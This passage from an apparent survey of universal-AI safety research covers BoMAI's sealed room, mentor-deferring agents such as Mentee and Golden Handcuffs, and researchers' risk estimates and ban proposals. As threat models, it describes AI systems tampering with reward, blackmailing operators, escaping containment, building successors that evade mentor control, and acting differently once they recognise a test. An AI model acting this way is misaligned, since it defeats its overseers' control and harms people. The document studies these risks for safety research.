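A harsher penalty also slows learning. If an accurate model of the room needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, the crude one must accumulate about 1,000 bits more prediction loss before BoMAI switches to the accurate one at β = 1/2, and about 2,000 bits more at β = 1/4. In the 2021 journal version, Cohen and colleagues also made the penalty count a program's internal states, because doubling their number is equivalent to adding a cell of memory.

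### The mentor and the theorems

BoMAI explores by handing control to a human mentor for some whole episodes and learning from what happens, rather than by acting at random. The mentor is a different person from the operator. The probability that BoMAI hands over control is proportional to how much it expects to learn about the world and about how the mentor acts, up to a maximum of 1.

Cohen and colleagues first prove that the squares of the probabilities of calling on the mentor in each episode have a finite expected sum. The mentor's share of episodes must therefore shrink towards zero, but the mentor may never stop being needed. If the probability in episode i were 1/i, for example, the squares would have a finite sum, yet the mentor would be needed about 14 times on average in the first million episodes and would still be needed occasionally after that, without end. The proof also gives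 an upper bound on the sum, inversely proportional to the weight the prior gives to the true world and the true mentor. If that weight is 2^−100, the bound is around 10^30 multiplied by two other constants, which is too large to be useful for planning a project.

The second main result is that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually equals or exceeds the mentor's, to within any chosen margin. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, because it would learn all it could from its observations. Given enough data about cancer, for instance, it might propose treatments that the mentor would never have thought of. The theorem doesn't cover this guess. Both results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.

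The safety theorem also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current rewards uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. BoMAI plans with only its single most probable model, whereas AIXI averages over all of them. With enough experience that model becomes accurate, and with a small enough β it probably uses no more memory than the true one. If so, the assumption implies that outside events don't affect the current rewards in that model. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

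### How strong are the room and the memory assumption?

Cohen and colleagues propose a design for the room and think a nation or a large company could afford it. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box, all inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They consider the risk to the operator much smaller than a coal miner's.

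The glass box still needs a solid support, and vibrations could carry a message through it. They would dampen the vibrations and mask what remains with noise, which limits how much information escapes but doesn't reduce it to zero. They also consider neutrinos, although a human body blocks only about one every few years. This care makes the sealed room plausible on paper, but nobody has built one, and they admit that damping the vibrations is an unsolved engineering problem.

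The evidence for the memory assumption is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues took ten environments from a public leaderboard of game-playing and robot-control programs, and found for each the smallest neural network that scored above the median. Larger environments tended to need wider networks. A pendulum described by 3 numbers needed a layer of 8 units, and a two-legged walker described by 24 needed 400. But a harder course for the same walker, also with 24 numbers, needed 1,600, so difficulty mattered as well as size. Many such networks choose actions without modelling the world, so their width is a poor guide to how much memory a world model needs.

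Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they had found no such data. The 2021 version presents the same ten results.

### Before the limit

The safety theorem is about what eventually happens, and a machine could do a great deal of harm before then. Cohen and colleagues answer this only informally. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to form a dangerous plan. BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, but in its first episodes it can learn the effect of opening the door, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly.

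In the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen offered prizes for comments on an earlier version. In a discussion of the design, one reader suggested that distant superintelligences could control BoMAI before it became harmless, much as the simulators in the malign prior argument control a predictor. The order in which BoMAI learns things would not prevent this, because the plan would belong to the beings inside a model and not to BoMAI. The memory penalty might, because it leaves a model little room for a civilization during an episode. But the civilization could do its thinking between episodes, when memory use is not penalized, so the penalty alone does not rule out this kind of control.

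### What BoMAI would be good for

BoMAI's reward depends on the operator's verdict before the door opens, so it has an incentive to give convincing answers but no separate incentive to give correct ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this fault tolerable because people can correct a harmless machine by trial and error. When an answer turns out to be wrong, the operators can use another episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal, and they can become better judges over time. A forum commenter replied that two episodes are not enough, because the counter-argument is also optimized to sound good and needs an answer too, and the number of episodes needed to check one claim could grow very quickly.

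The 2021 version describes two variants that aim more directly at truth. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question before the operator, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator states the probability of some event, and the agent's score depends on how accurate that probability turns out to be. If the event happens, an operator who moved from 50% to 90% has raised the score from −1 to about −0.15, using base-2 logarithms. The agent's predictions treat the record of outcomes as something its actions can't affect, so it has no reason to rig the events.

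Cohen and colleagues take the possibility of blackmail more seriously, in which BoMAI would threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They reply that it can only act through the operator, who could make any threat empty by doing nothing after leaving the room. But people would build such a machine in order to act on its advice. BoMAI has no incentive either to harm people outside or to avoid harming them, so an operator who leaves with a new drug design can't be sure which parts of it are safe to use.

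BoMAI itself can't be tested by experiment, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. A practical version would have to use shortcuts in place of exhaustive planning and the search for the most probable model. Cohen has acknowledged that each shortcut would need checking, since it could introduce smaller optimizers with aims of their own.

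## Proposed safe agents that defer to a mentor

BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor. Universal-AI researchers have proposed several other agents that do the same, but without a sealed room and in environments where some mistakes are permanent. The mathematical reason for relying on a mentor is that an agent sure to learn the best behaviour by its own experiments will eventually try something fatal.

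### Why thorough exploration is fatal

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected reward in every computable environment approaches the best they could still get from their current position. AIXI lacks this property. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent called Inq, which explores more often the more it expects to learn, has it as long as it doesn't plan too far ahead. Thompson sampling and BayesExp have a weaker version, in which the shortfall from the best achievable reward disappears only on average over time.

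Suppose an agent has tried some sequence of actions ten times. There is a computable environment that behaves like the real one until the eleventh attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out, so an agent that does well in every computable environment has to make the eleventh attempt. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 of them is about 0.004%.

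Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some point on the agent never gets another recognizable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities.

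The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. An agent with a perfectly secure brick on its reward button would violate this assumption, but the theorem's conclusion holds for Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq even without the assumption.

The three researchers think it is reasonable that AIXI eventually gives up on exploration. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59, so it explores. If it tries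 again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. The expected value of another try is then at most 0.46, so the agent stops.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent called Mentee, which maximizes expected reward except when it hands control to a mentor. Like BoMAI, it hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the probability of handing over control shrinks to zero and that Mentee's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, provided that its discounting keeps its horizon bounded.

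They tested an approximation on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever, while other cells sometimes paid 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random except to avoid them. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other learners kept exploring until they fell into traps. The test shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, though this one knew where every trap was.

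Mentee's exploration is only as dangerous as its mentor. But Mentee can still enter a trap when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly generalizes from what it has seen and expects a high reward there.

### Judging plans by the worst plausible model

The agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define deals with this second danger. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy π whose value is highest in the worst of these models:

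$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

Here 𝓜^β is the set of models it kept, and V is the expected discounted reward in model ν.

Suppose a robot earns 0.5 a step where it is and could earn 1 a step by crossing an untested bridge. It assigns 90% probability to a model in which the bridge holds and 6% to one in which the bridge collapses and all rewards end. The remaining 4% is spread over many other models in which the bridge holds. An ordinary maximizer of expected reward crosses, because crossing is worth 0.94 a step on average. With β = 0.95, the first model's 90% is not enough, so the robot also keeps the model in which the bridge collapses. Crossing is then worth 0 in the worst case, and the robot stays. With β = 0.85, it would keep only the first model and cross.

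A pessimist like this would learn very little by itself, so it sometimes asks a mentor to choose the next action. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor to act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the robot draws a world where the bridge holds and a mentor who would cross, the mentor's value is 1 and the robot's worst-case value is 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the robot then asks 25% of the time. It always asks when every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

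Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking goes to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, there is a model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever, so no earlier experience can count against it. If β is high enough for the agent to keep this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

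Let w be the prior weight of that altered model. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million and designers want this chance to be below 0.1%, they have to set β to at least 0.999999999. The weight may start far smaller than one in a million, but designers can raise it by letting the mentor act for a while first.

A program only has to be able to check for the event within the time and memory limits that designers set for the agent's models. The designers don't have to describe the event, and neither they nor the mentor has to recognize it when it happens. People who approve or block an agent's actions may fail to see that a complicated sequence leads to disaster, but they might never have carried out that sequence themselves, because it is so complicated and unfamiliar.

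Raising β toward 1 does not make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor, a possibility Cohen and Hutter had considered. In their counterexample, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually picks heads more than half the time. An observer who suspects the coin is biased will at some point be 99% sure of it, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

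That observer's verdict is itself an unprecedented event, so a very pessimistic agent should almost never be the first to cause it. Both results can hold only because the mentor usually makes the final flip that convinces the observer. The agent can bring the world close to an event and then ask for help, and the mentor can cause the event just by behaving as usual.

### Imitation that asks when it is unsure

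An agent that only imitates people can still go wrong in situations the people never faced. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as it would for a driver who gets a new car after every crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption.

Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates (the demonstrator). It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

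Suppose the imitator has two plausible models of a doctor. In one, she prescribes the standard drug 70% of the time, an alternative 28% and an experimental drug 2%. In the other, the figures are 40%, 60% and 0%. The imitator gives each drug the lower of its two probabilities, so it prescribes the standard drug 40% of the time, the alternative 28% and the experimental drug never. It asks the doctor the remaining 32% of the time. If one of its models is correct, the imitator is never more likely than the doctor to take any given action without asking. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that found the two models equally likely would average them and prescribe the experimental drug 1% of the time.

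In a simulated test, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of her. On average over 20 runs, it asked her about 487 times in 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. Clients would quit if the recommendations stopped fitting their tastes, but none did.

The general guarantees are much weaker than this performance. Cohen and colleagues bound the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, so asking becomes rare. If the half million models started out equally likely, the bound for the travel agency would be about 10^50, which is too large to predict how often the imitator would ask. They also prove that an event unlikely enough under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator, but the bound improves very slowly as the event gets rarer. Both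 results require the true model of the demonstrator to be one of the imitator's hypotheses, though Cohen and colleagues concede that no computational model will match a real person exactly. Designers also have to estimate the true model's prior weight to choose how cautious the imitator should be.

### Keeping a reward maximizer close to a person

Developers train language models first to imitate and then to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the original predictions. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen exempted agents tightly constrained in this way from his criticism of other safety proposals. Two years later, he and others worked out how tight the constraint has to be.

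The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would get that the actions came from the trained agent rather than the original predictor. If the original predictor is the averaging imitator of the doctor, an agent that always prescribed the experimental drug would incur a penalty of log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, for the first prescription. If the doctor would never prescribe the drug, the penalty measured against her real behaviour would be infinite. An agent can therefore stay close to a good imitation of a person while doing things the person would never do.

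More data help surprisingly little, because the agent can still wait for a simple new event before it departs from human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues show that, for the agent to be safe, designers have to keep the allowed penalty below a limit that depends on how complicated the simplest event that has not yet happened is. In their example, the simplest new thing that happened to a reader in the past month takes longer to describe than the simplest new thing in the reader's second month of life. In the long run, though, the length of the description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers of self-driving cars have met a practical version of the problem, because new road conditions keep turning up however much data they collect.

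A limit on the difference in probabilities instead would be worse. If no event's probability could change by more than 1%, the agent could behave exactly like a person 99% of the time and seize control of its reward the other 1%, even if the imitation of the person were perfect.

Gao and others (2023) studied a simpler form of the problem. They built a "real" reward function and a substitute that took less computation and almost agreed with it on a model's usual behaviour, then trained the model on the substitute. As the model's KL divergence from its original version grew, its score on the real reward function rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. Cohen and colleagues' experiment with Mixtral doesn't test whether seizing control of reward would count as simple behaviour for a neural network.

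They propose using the cautious imitator as the original policy. If its set of models includes the true model of the doctor, it never gives an action a higher probability than she does. The penalty for an action is then at least as large as with a perfect copy of her, and it is infinite for an action she would never take. This imitator is intractable, so they could not test the proposal.

### Golden Handcuffs

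Ebtekar and Cohen make an agent similarly cautious by changing only its beliefs about reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments that can give a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new, so they call it Golden Handcuffs. Designers could get the same effect without changing the prior by rescaling all real rewards to the top of the range the prior allows, for example between 0.99 and 1, which corresponds to L = 99.

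At each step, the agent calculates the value of its best plan, which is the expected normalized discounted reward averaged over its environments. If this value is −1 or lower, one of its trusted mentors chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent usually carries out its plan, but with a probability that falls over time, it picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for a longer stretch, called a rollout. Rollouts let the agent discover good strategies that it would never have risked trying itself.

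Suppose the agent's best plan earns 0.9 a step but carries a risk p of an immediate and permanent reward of −L. The agent hands over when

$$0.9\,(1-p) - Lp \le -1, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge \frac{1.9}{L+0.9}$$

The agent becomes cautious long before that point. For example, it may have a safe reward of 0.9 per step and a new scheme that would give 1 per step, but with probability p would give −L per step forever. It accepts the scheme only if p is below 0.1/(L + 1).

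| L | Risk in its best plan at which it hands over | Largest risk it accepts to go from 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.19% | 0.01% |

An agent that feared nothing worse than a reward of 0 would accept the new scheme at any risk below 10%.

### What the agent can promise

The performance theorem concerns the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of its best mentor. For any chosen margin, the number of the first T steps on which regret exceeds that margin grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), for every ε > 0. Ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion.

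The constants are large, however. With L = 100, a discount factor of 0.99, one mentor and a prior weight of 2^−100 for the true environment, Ebtekar and Cohen's explicit bound on the total squared shortfall is uninformative until the agent has taken more than 10^19 steps. At one step a second, that is longer than the age of the universe. Mentors are also in control much of the time at first. On the schedule used in the proof, a rollout after a million steps lasts about 230 steps, and a new one starts about 100 steps after the last one ends, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. Their share falls to about 26% after a billion steps and 4% after a trillion. Designers could choose another schedule, but they would need a new proof.

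The safety theorem relies on the same kind of hypothesis as the pessimistic agent's. For any event that has never happened, the universal prior contains programs that match all past experience and give reward −L forever once the event happens. Leike and Hutter's hell environment traps AIXI with a similar threat, but here the designers want the agent to take it seriously. The shorter the program that detects the event, the more weight these hypotheses have. If that program is K bits long and L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the agent never causes the event by its own choice until a mentor has caused it.

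The protection doesn't end the first time a mentor causes the event. If L is 1,000 times larger than the theorem requires, the agent can't cause the event by its own choice until the event has happened at least 36 times.

Golden Handcuffs is simpler than the pessimistic agent and can learn from several mentors. Its performance guarantee includes a rate, and its safety bound doesn't loosen in more complicated environments. It maximizes ordinary expected reward whenever it acts by itself, so designers don't need a separate worst-case calculation.

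### Safe mentors and new harms

All these agents rely on mentors who avoid disaster, which is difficult because a mentor takes over whatever situation the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen list this problem as needing further study. In the coin example, a mentor who behaved normally completed an event that the agent had set up. A chemical plant could go wrong in the same way if the agent slowly filled a tank to the brim and the mentor then added the usual daily amount. Mentors would need to act safely in the situations the agent leaves them in, as well as in those they would have reached themselves.

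The guarantee also covers only unprecedented harms. If mentors sometimes mislead customers, the agent may eventually do the same whenever that increases its reward. "Misleading a thousand customers in one day" might still count as unprecedented, but only if the agent's L is large enough to cover the longer description.

L has to double with every extra bit of description. Even without the constant C, L must be about a million for an event that takes 20 bits to describe. A program that recognizes a chemical spill in camera images might need a million bits, so L would have to be at least 2^1,000,000. The theorem can still help if the spill begins with something simpler, such as the first time the agent uses a particular command. But a larger L also makes the agent hand over more often. Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on the expected number of handovers caused by low predicted value grows in proportion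 to L. With L = 100 and the other figures above, it is about 690,000 steps over the agent's lifetime.

The agent would also hand over to a mentor before some harmless new events. For example, the number of steps taken so far is part of the agent's history, so with a large enough L it would hand over at step 1,048,576, which takes few bits to describe because it is 2^20. More seriously, the agent can't be the first to achieve something that is easy to describe but beyond its mentors' abilities, such as a cure that no doctor has found. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe.

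The agent could also escape the mentor's control by building a successor that does not defer to a mentor. The agent plans as if it will never defer, much as Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible agents plan as if they will never be interrupted again, so it has no reason to give a successor the same rule. A mentor could then override the original agent but might be unable to stop the successor.

Finally, nobody can run these agents as defined. Golden Handcuffs is incomputable, and no algorithm can always decide whether its predicted value has fallen to −1. The pessimistic agent has a version limited to quickly computable models, but it is still extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate universal prediction well enough to replace the exact calculation, and they cite work by Xu and others (2025) on training networks to be pessimistic. But this substitution might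 remove the protection. Under the universal prior, anything new could bring −L, even though the agent has never received such a reward. A network trained only on rewards between 0 and 1 might learn that −L never happens, and the agent would then have no reason to defer to its mentor. Developers would have to train the network to predict that new situations could bring −L, and then check that it still did so in situations unlike any in its training.

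## What universal-AI researchers say about the risk

The people who designed these cautious agents think an ordinary reward maximizer could be catastrophic once it became capable enough. Other researchers who built or extended the theory of AIXI are less sure. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, what people should do about it, and how much the theory can help answer either question.

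### Shane Legg

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly about the mathematics of universal agents. At the end, he writes that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and even bring great prosperity.

A year later he didn't expect the preparation to be finished in time. According to *halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009), a blog post about his slides, he predicted that there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI" by the early 2020s. Friendly AI was a name for research on machines that would be safe for people however intelligent they became.

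In 2011 Legg answered an emailed questionnaire about AI risk. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He put the chance that badly built AI would cause human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

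He also doubted that people could work out how to make AI safe before they knew how to build it. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem and thought an abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of general AI, even though he had just written a thesis on the most complete abstract model available. He didn't think the theory settled how fast a machine could improve itself, either. Self-improvement could be very fast, or it could be impossible, because even optimal algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

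Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 2026 report he wrote at Google DeepMind with Genewein, Hutter, Orseau, Wyeth and others focuses more on forecasting. They recommend tracking how far machines have automated AI research, a modest measure that they think could help people predict progress and perhaps steer it.

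### Marcus Hutter

In a 2012 article on whether intelligence can explode, Hutter mainly tried to clarify the question. He distinguished machines that only think faster from machines that become more intelligent, and considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. The same year, he guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its own reward.

Ten years later he made a much stronger claim. The public article that he and Cohen wrote about their 2022 paper argues that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". They suggest that governments might outlaw agents that use large amounts of computing power to make long-range plans in settings they share with people. They also warn armed forces that they couldn't use such an agent as a weapon, because they couldn't direct it. They thought so few organizations were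 trying to build one that it might be possible to persuade them to do something safer.

The article says that all this depends on "a handful of plausible assumptions", and it gives no probability that they hold. Although Hutter's emphasis had changed a great deal, his two positions are therefore compatible in principle, because an AIXI that expected people to catch it tampering with its reward would leave the reward alone.

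### Schmidhuber, Orseau and Leike

Jürgen Schmidhuber led research at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Hutter developed AIXI. Hutter was Legg's thesis adviser and Schmidhuber the co-adviser, according to USI's notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Schmidhuber has been much less worried about the risk than Hutter or Legg. In a 2023 newspaper interview, he said that nobody could stop the advance of AI, and that machines far more intelligent than humans would lose interest in humans.

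Even if he is right about that, Cohen and Hutter's argument implies that people wouldn't be safe. An agent that wanted all the available energy to protect its camera could endanger the people using some of that energy without taking any interest in them.

Laurent Orseau has mostly treated the danger as a design problem. His papers on the delusion box and on interruptible agents don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

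Jan Leike wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI under Hutter, then moved from theory to working on the systems that companies train. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI's "superalignment" team, warning that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying safety had taken second place to new products.

Cohen disagrees with the team's main method. In a September 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy podcast, he described it as a chain of AI overseers, each checking a slightly more capable one. He thinks reinforcement learners would fail as overseers for the same reason they would fail as guards, because the most capable one could secure the maximum reward for all of them. He would be happy with the same chain if each AI imitated a person, since it would then amount to an organization of humans.

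### Cohen's estimate

Cohen is the only one of these researchers to have published a detailed calculation. He wrote *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* in 2022 for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization. The question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, at any later date, if people deploy human-level AI by 2070.

He lists the ways humanity could survive and gives each a probability. Here an agent is "dangerous" if it could take over the world, plans over the long term, and meets all six assumptions of the 2022 argument.

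| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments pass and enforce laws that prevent dangerous agents | 20% |
| One group, without the consent of every government affected, stops everyone else with weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| One group does the same with a very advanced AI that avoids at least one assumption | 13% |
| Fewer than ten people, companies or AIs ever run very advanced long-term agents carelessly | 3% |
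| Every very advanced agent that careless developers run happens to break an assumption | 10% |
| **Total** | **61%** |

That leaves 39% for catastrophe.

The first figure depends heavily on governments copying one another. Cohen gives the European Union a 90% chance of passing a suitable law, China 75%, the United States 60%, and ten other conditions 50% or 60% each. One is that Schmidhuber, then in Saudi Arabia, either retires before he can build dangerously advanced AI or finds nowhere he wants to live that allows it. If all thirteen were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be about 0.1%. Cohen optimistically assumes that the laws would be highly correlated and puts the chance at 30%, then reduces that by a third to allow for failures of enforcement.

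The last figure is low because a single agent that breaks none of the assumptions could be fatal. Cohen thinks there is a 40% chance that the assumption about rational learning fails in at least 40% of these agents, but only a 5% chance that it fails in at least 90% of them. If careless developers ran ten agents, and each had an independent 50% chance of breaking an assumption, the chance that all ten would do so is about one in a thousand. Cohen's 10% is higher because developers would probably use similar designs.

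### Why he calls the figures optimistic

Cohen says the probabilities are not his real beliefs. He set each one high enough that he would be willing to argue with anyone who wanted it higher. He also adds them as if no two routes could be open at once, which gives the largest possible total.

Adding the figures overstates the chance of avoiding catastrophe in another way. The last two figures apply only if nobody has already prevented dangerous agents, and the first three routes leave a 52% chance that nobody has. Multiplying the last two figures by 52% reduces them from 3 and 10 percentage points to about 1.6 and 5, which raises the probability of catastrophe to about 45%. Cohen also leaves out disasters that don't involve his argument, such as an agent that seeks power because of a flaw in its training.

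Cohen's numbers draw very little on the theory of universal AI. The reviewers of the 2022 paper accepted a conditional argument about what an agent would do if the paper's assumptions held. Cohen relies on his own judgement for how likely India is to pass a law, whether any group would try to police every programmer in the world, and how often the assumptions would fail in practice. He defends the last of these judgements at length, but he doesn't derive the numbers from a theorem.

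The result is also very sensitive to the probability given to the last route. A reader who agrees with Alex Turner that training rarely produces agents that pursue reward might put it at 50%. The total would then be 101%, and Cohen's method would no longer show that any risk remained. His 39% is a minimum only for people who think the assumptions will usually hold. It falls within Legg's range of 5% to 50% only by coincidence, because Legg was talking about extinction within a year of human-level AI.

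### A ban on long-term planning agents

Cohen told the University of Oxford in 2022 that the time to act might be now, while such agents were still hypothetical. In April 2024 he, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published a proposal in *Science* on "long-term planning agents" (LTPAs), algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period. They write that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

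The argument for a ban instead of a safety test is that a test must either give the agent a real chance to escape or deceive it. Cohen said on the Center for AI Policy podcast that deception might work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail with the first agent that realized it was being tested. The ban would last until someone could show that a capable agent of this kind was safe.

Regulators would need a way to recognize these agents before anyone built them. Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the computing power and kind of training that could produce them. Systems trained with less computing power would be exempt, and so would pure imitators of people. The rule would presumably also exempt a short-sighted agent such as BoMAI. But the pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter designed plans for the long term, so the rule might ban a capable version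 until its designers could verify its safety. Cohen accepted that the rule would catch some harmless systems, but thought waiting for a more exact one would be too risky.

*Position* (2025) argues that computing power, which existing rules often use as a measure of potential harm, is an inadequate measure for agents that plan. It favors regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out by themselves. Cohen himself called the computing-power measure crude. It is most useful for deciding which systems are too weak to worry about, and less useful for identifying which of the others are dangerous.

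By October 2026 no country appeared to have enacted a ban like the one proposed in *Science*. SB 1047, the California bill that Cohen discussed on the podcast, would have covered cases where AI caused mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage. He supported its aims but said it wasn't really about losing control of AI. The state's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Cohen conceded that a full ban might not be politically feasible at first, and proposed export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests in the meantime. He also wanted more academic debate before any such law, and complained that some researchers prevent that debate by saying they don't deal in speculation, and others by saying they are more concerned about a different problem without explaining why this one is unimportant.

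### Should the alignment community have kept working on AIXI?

Cole Wyeth criticizes researchers who do take the risk seriously. He argues that nearly all the main groups working on agent theory have built their own frameworks and mathematical tools instead of extending AIXI. He found nothing in a 2024 survey of technical AI safety that advanced the theory of AIXI or even used its tools, and thought some of the last major progress had come in Leike's thesis.

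People who set AIXI aside usually argue that it is unrealistic in the respects that matter most for safety, such as self-improvement. Wyeth thinks this is a reason to study its failures in detail. Researchers in computational complexity, for example, have often responded to an obstacle to a proof by proving that certain kinds of proof are impossible. If AIXI models a superintelligence well in a restricted setting, finding where it stops doing so could show when a problem like self-improvement arises. He also thinks the field is scattered and needs a common starting point, and that AIXI is the obvious candidate because most researchers in the area already know something about it.

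Critics had reasons to look beyond AIXI: Soares wanted a model that could represent a machine changing its own design, which AIXI's definition rules out. Abram Demski objects that Solomonoff induction is a poor model of a reasoner with limited computing power. Such a reasoner can be unsure of the thousandth digit of π even though the answer follows from facts it already knows. Solomonoff induction has no such uncertainty, because it has already run every calculation. Researchers at MIRI developed another theory, logical induction, for reasoners that have this uncertainty.

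Wyeth agrees with Demski's description but doesn't think it counts against AIXI, which he regards as a limit that practical systems approach. He is reluctant to replace Solomonoff induction with logical induction, a newer theory that he isn't convinced will last. He also suspects that reasoning about one's own reasoning becomes much less useful after the first level, so a perfect theory of it may be interesting but not essential.

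He has nevertheless become less confident in his defence of AIXI. He originally presented it as a rebuttal of nearly every criticism, but later called that "a drastic overstatement". He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but "insufficiently formal". His change of mind about the malign prior was part of this shift. The revision weakens his case against the critics, since they may have been right to look elsewhere, but his main request is still that they prove where AIXI fails.

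Some of that work has since begun. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues, the model-free AIQI and Golden Handcuffs all extended the theory in 2025 or 2026. But several of the people involved are Hutter's collaborators or former students, so the field may be growing without persuading the critics Wyeth was addressing.
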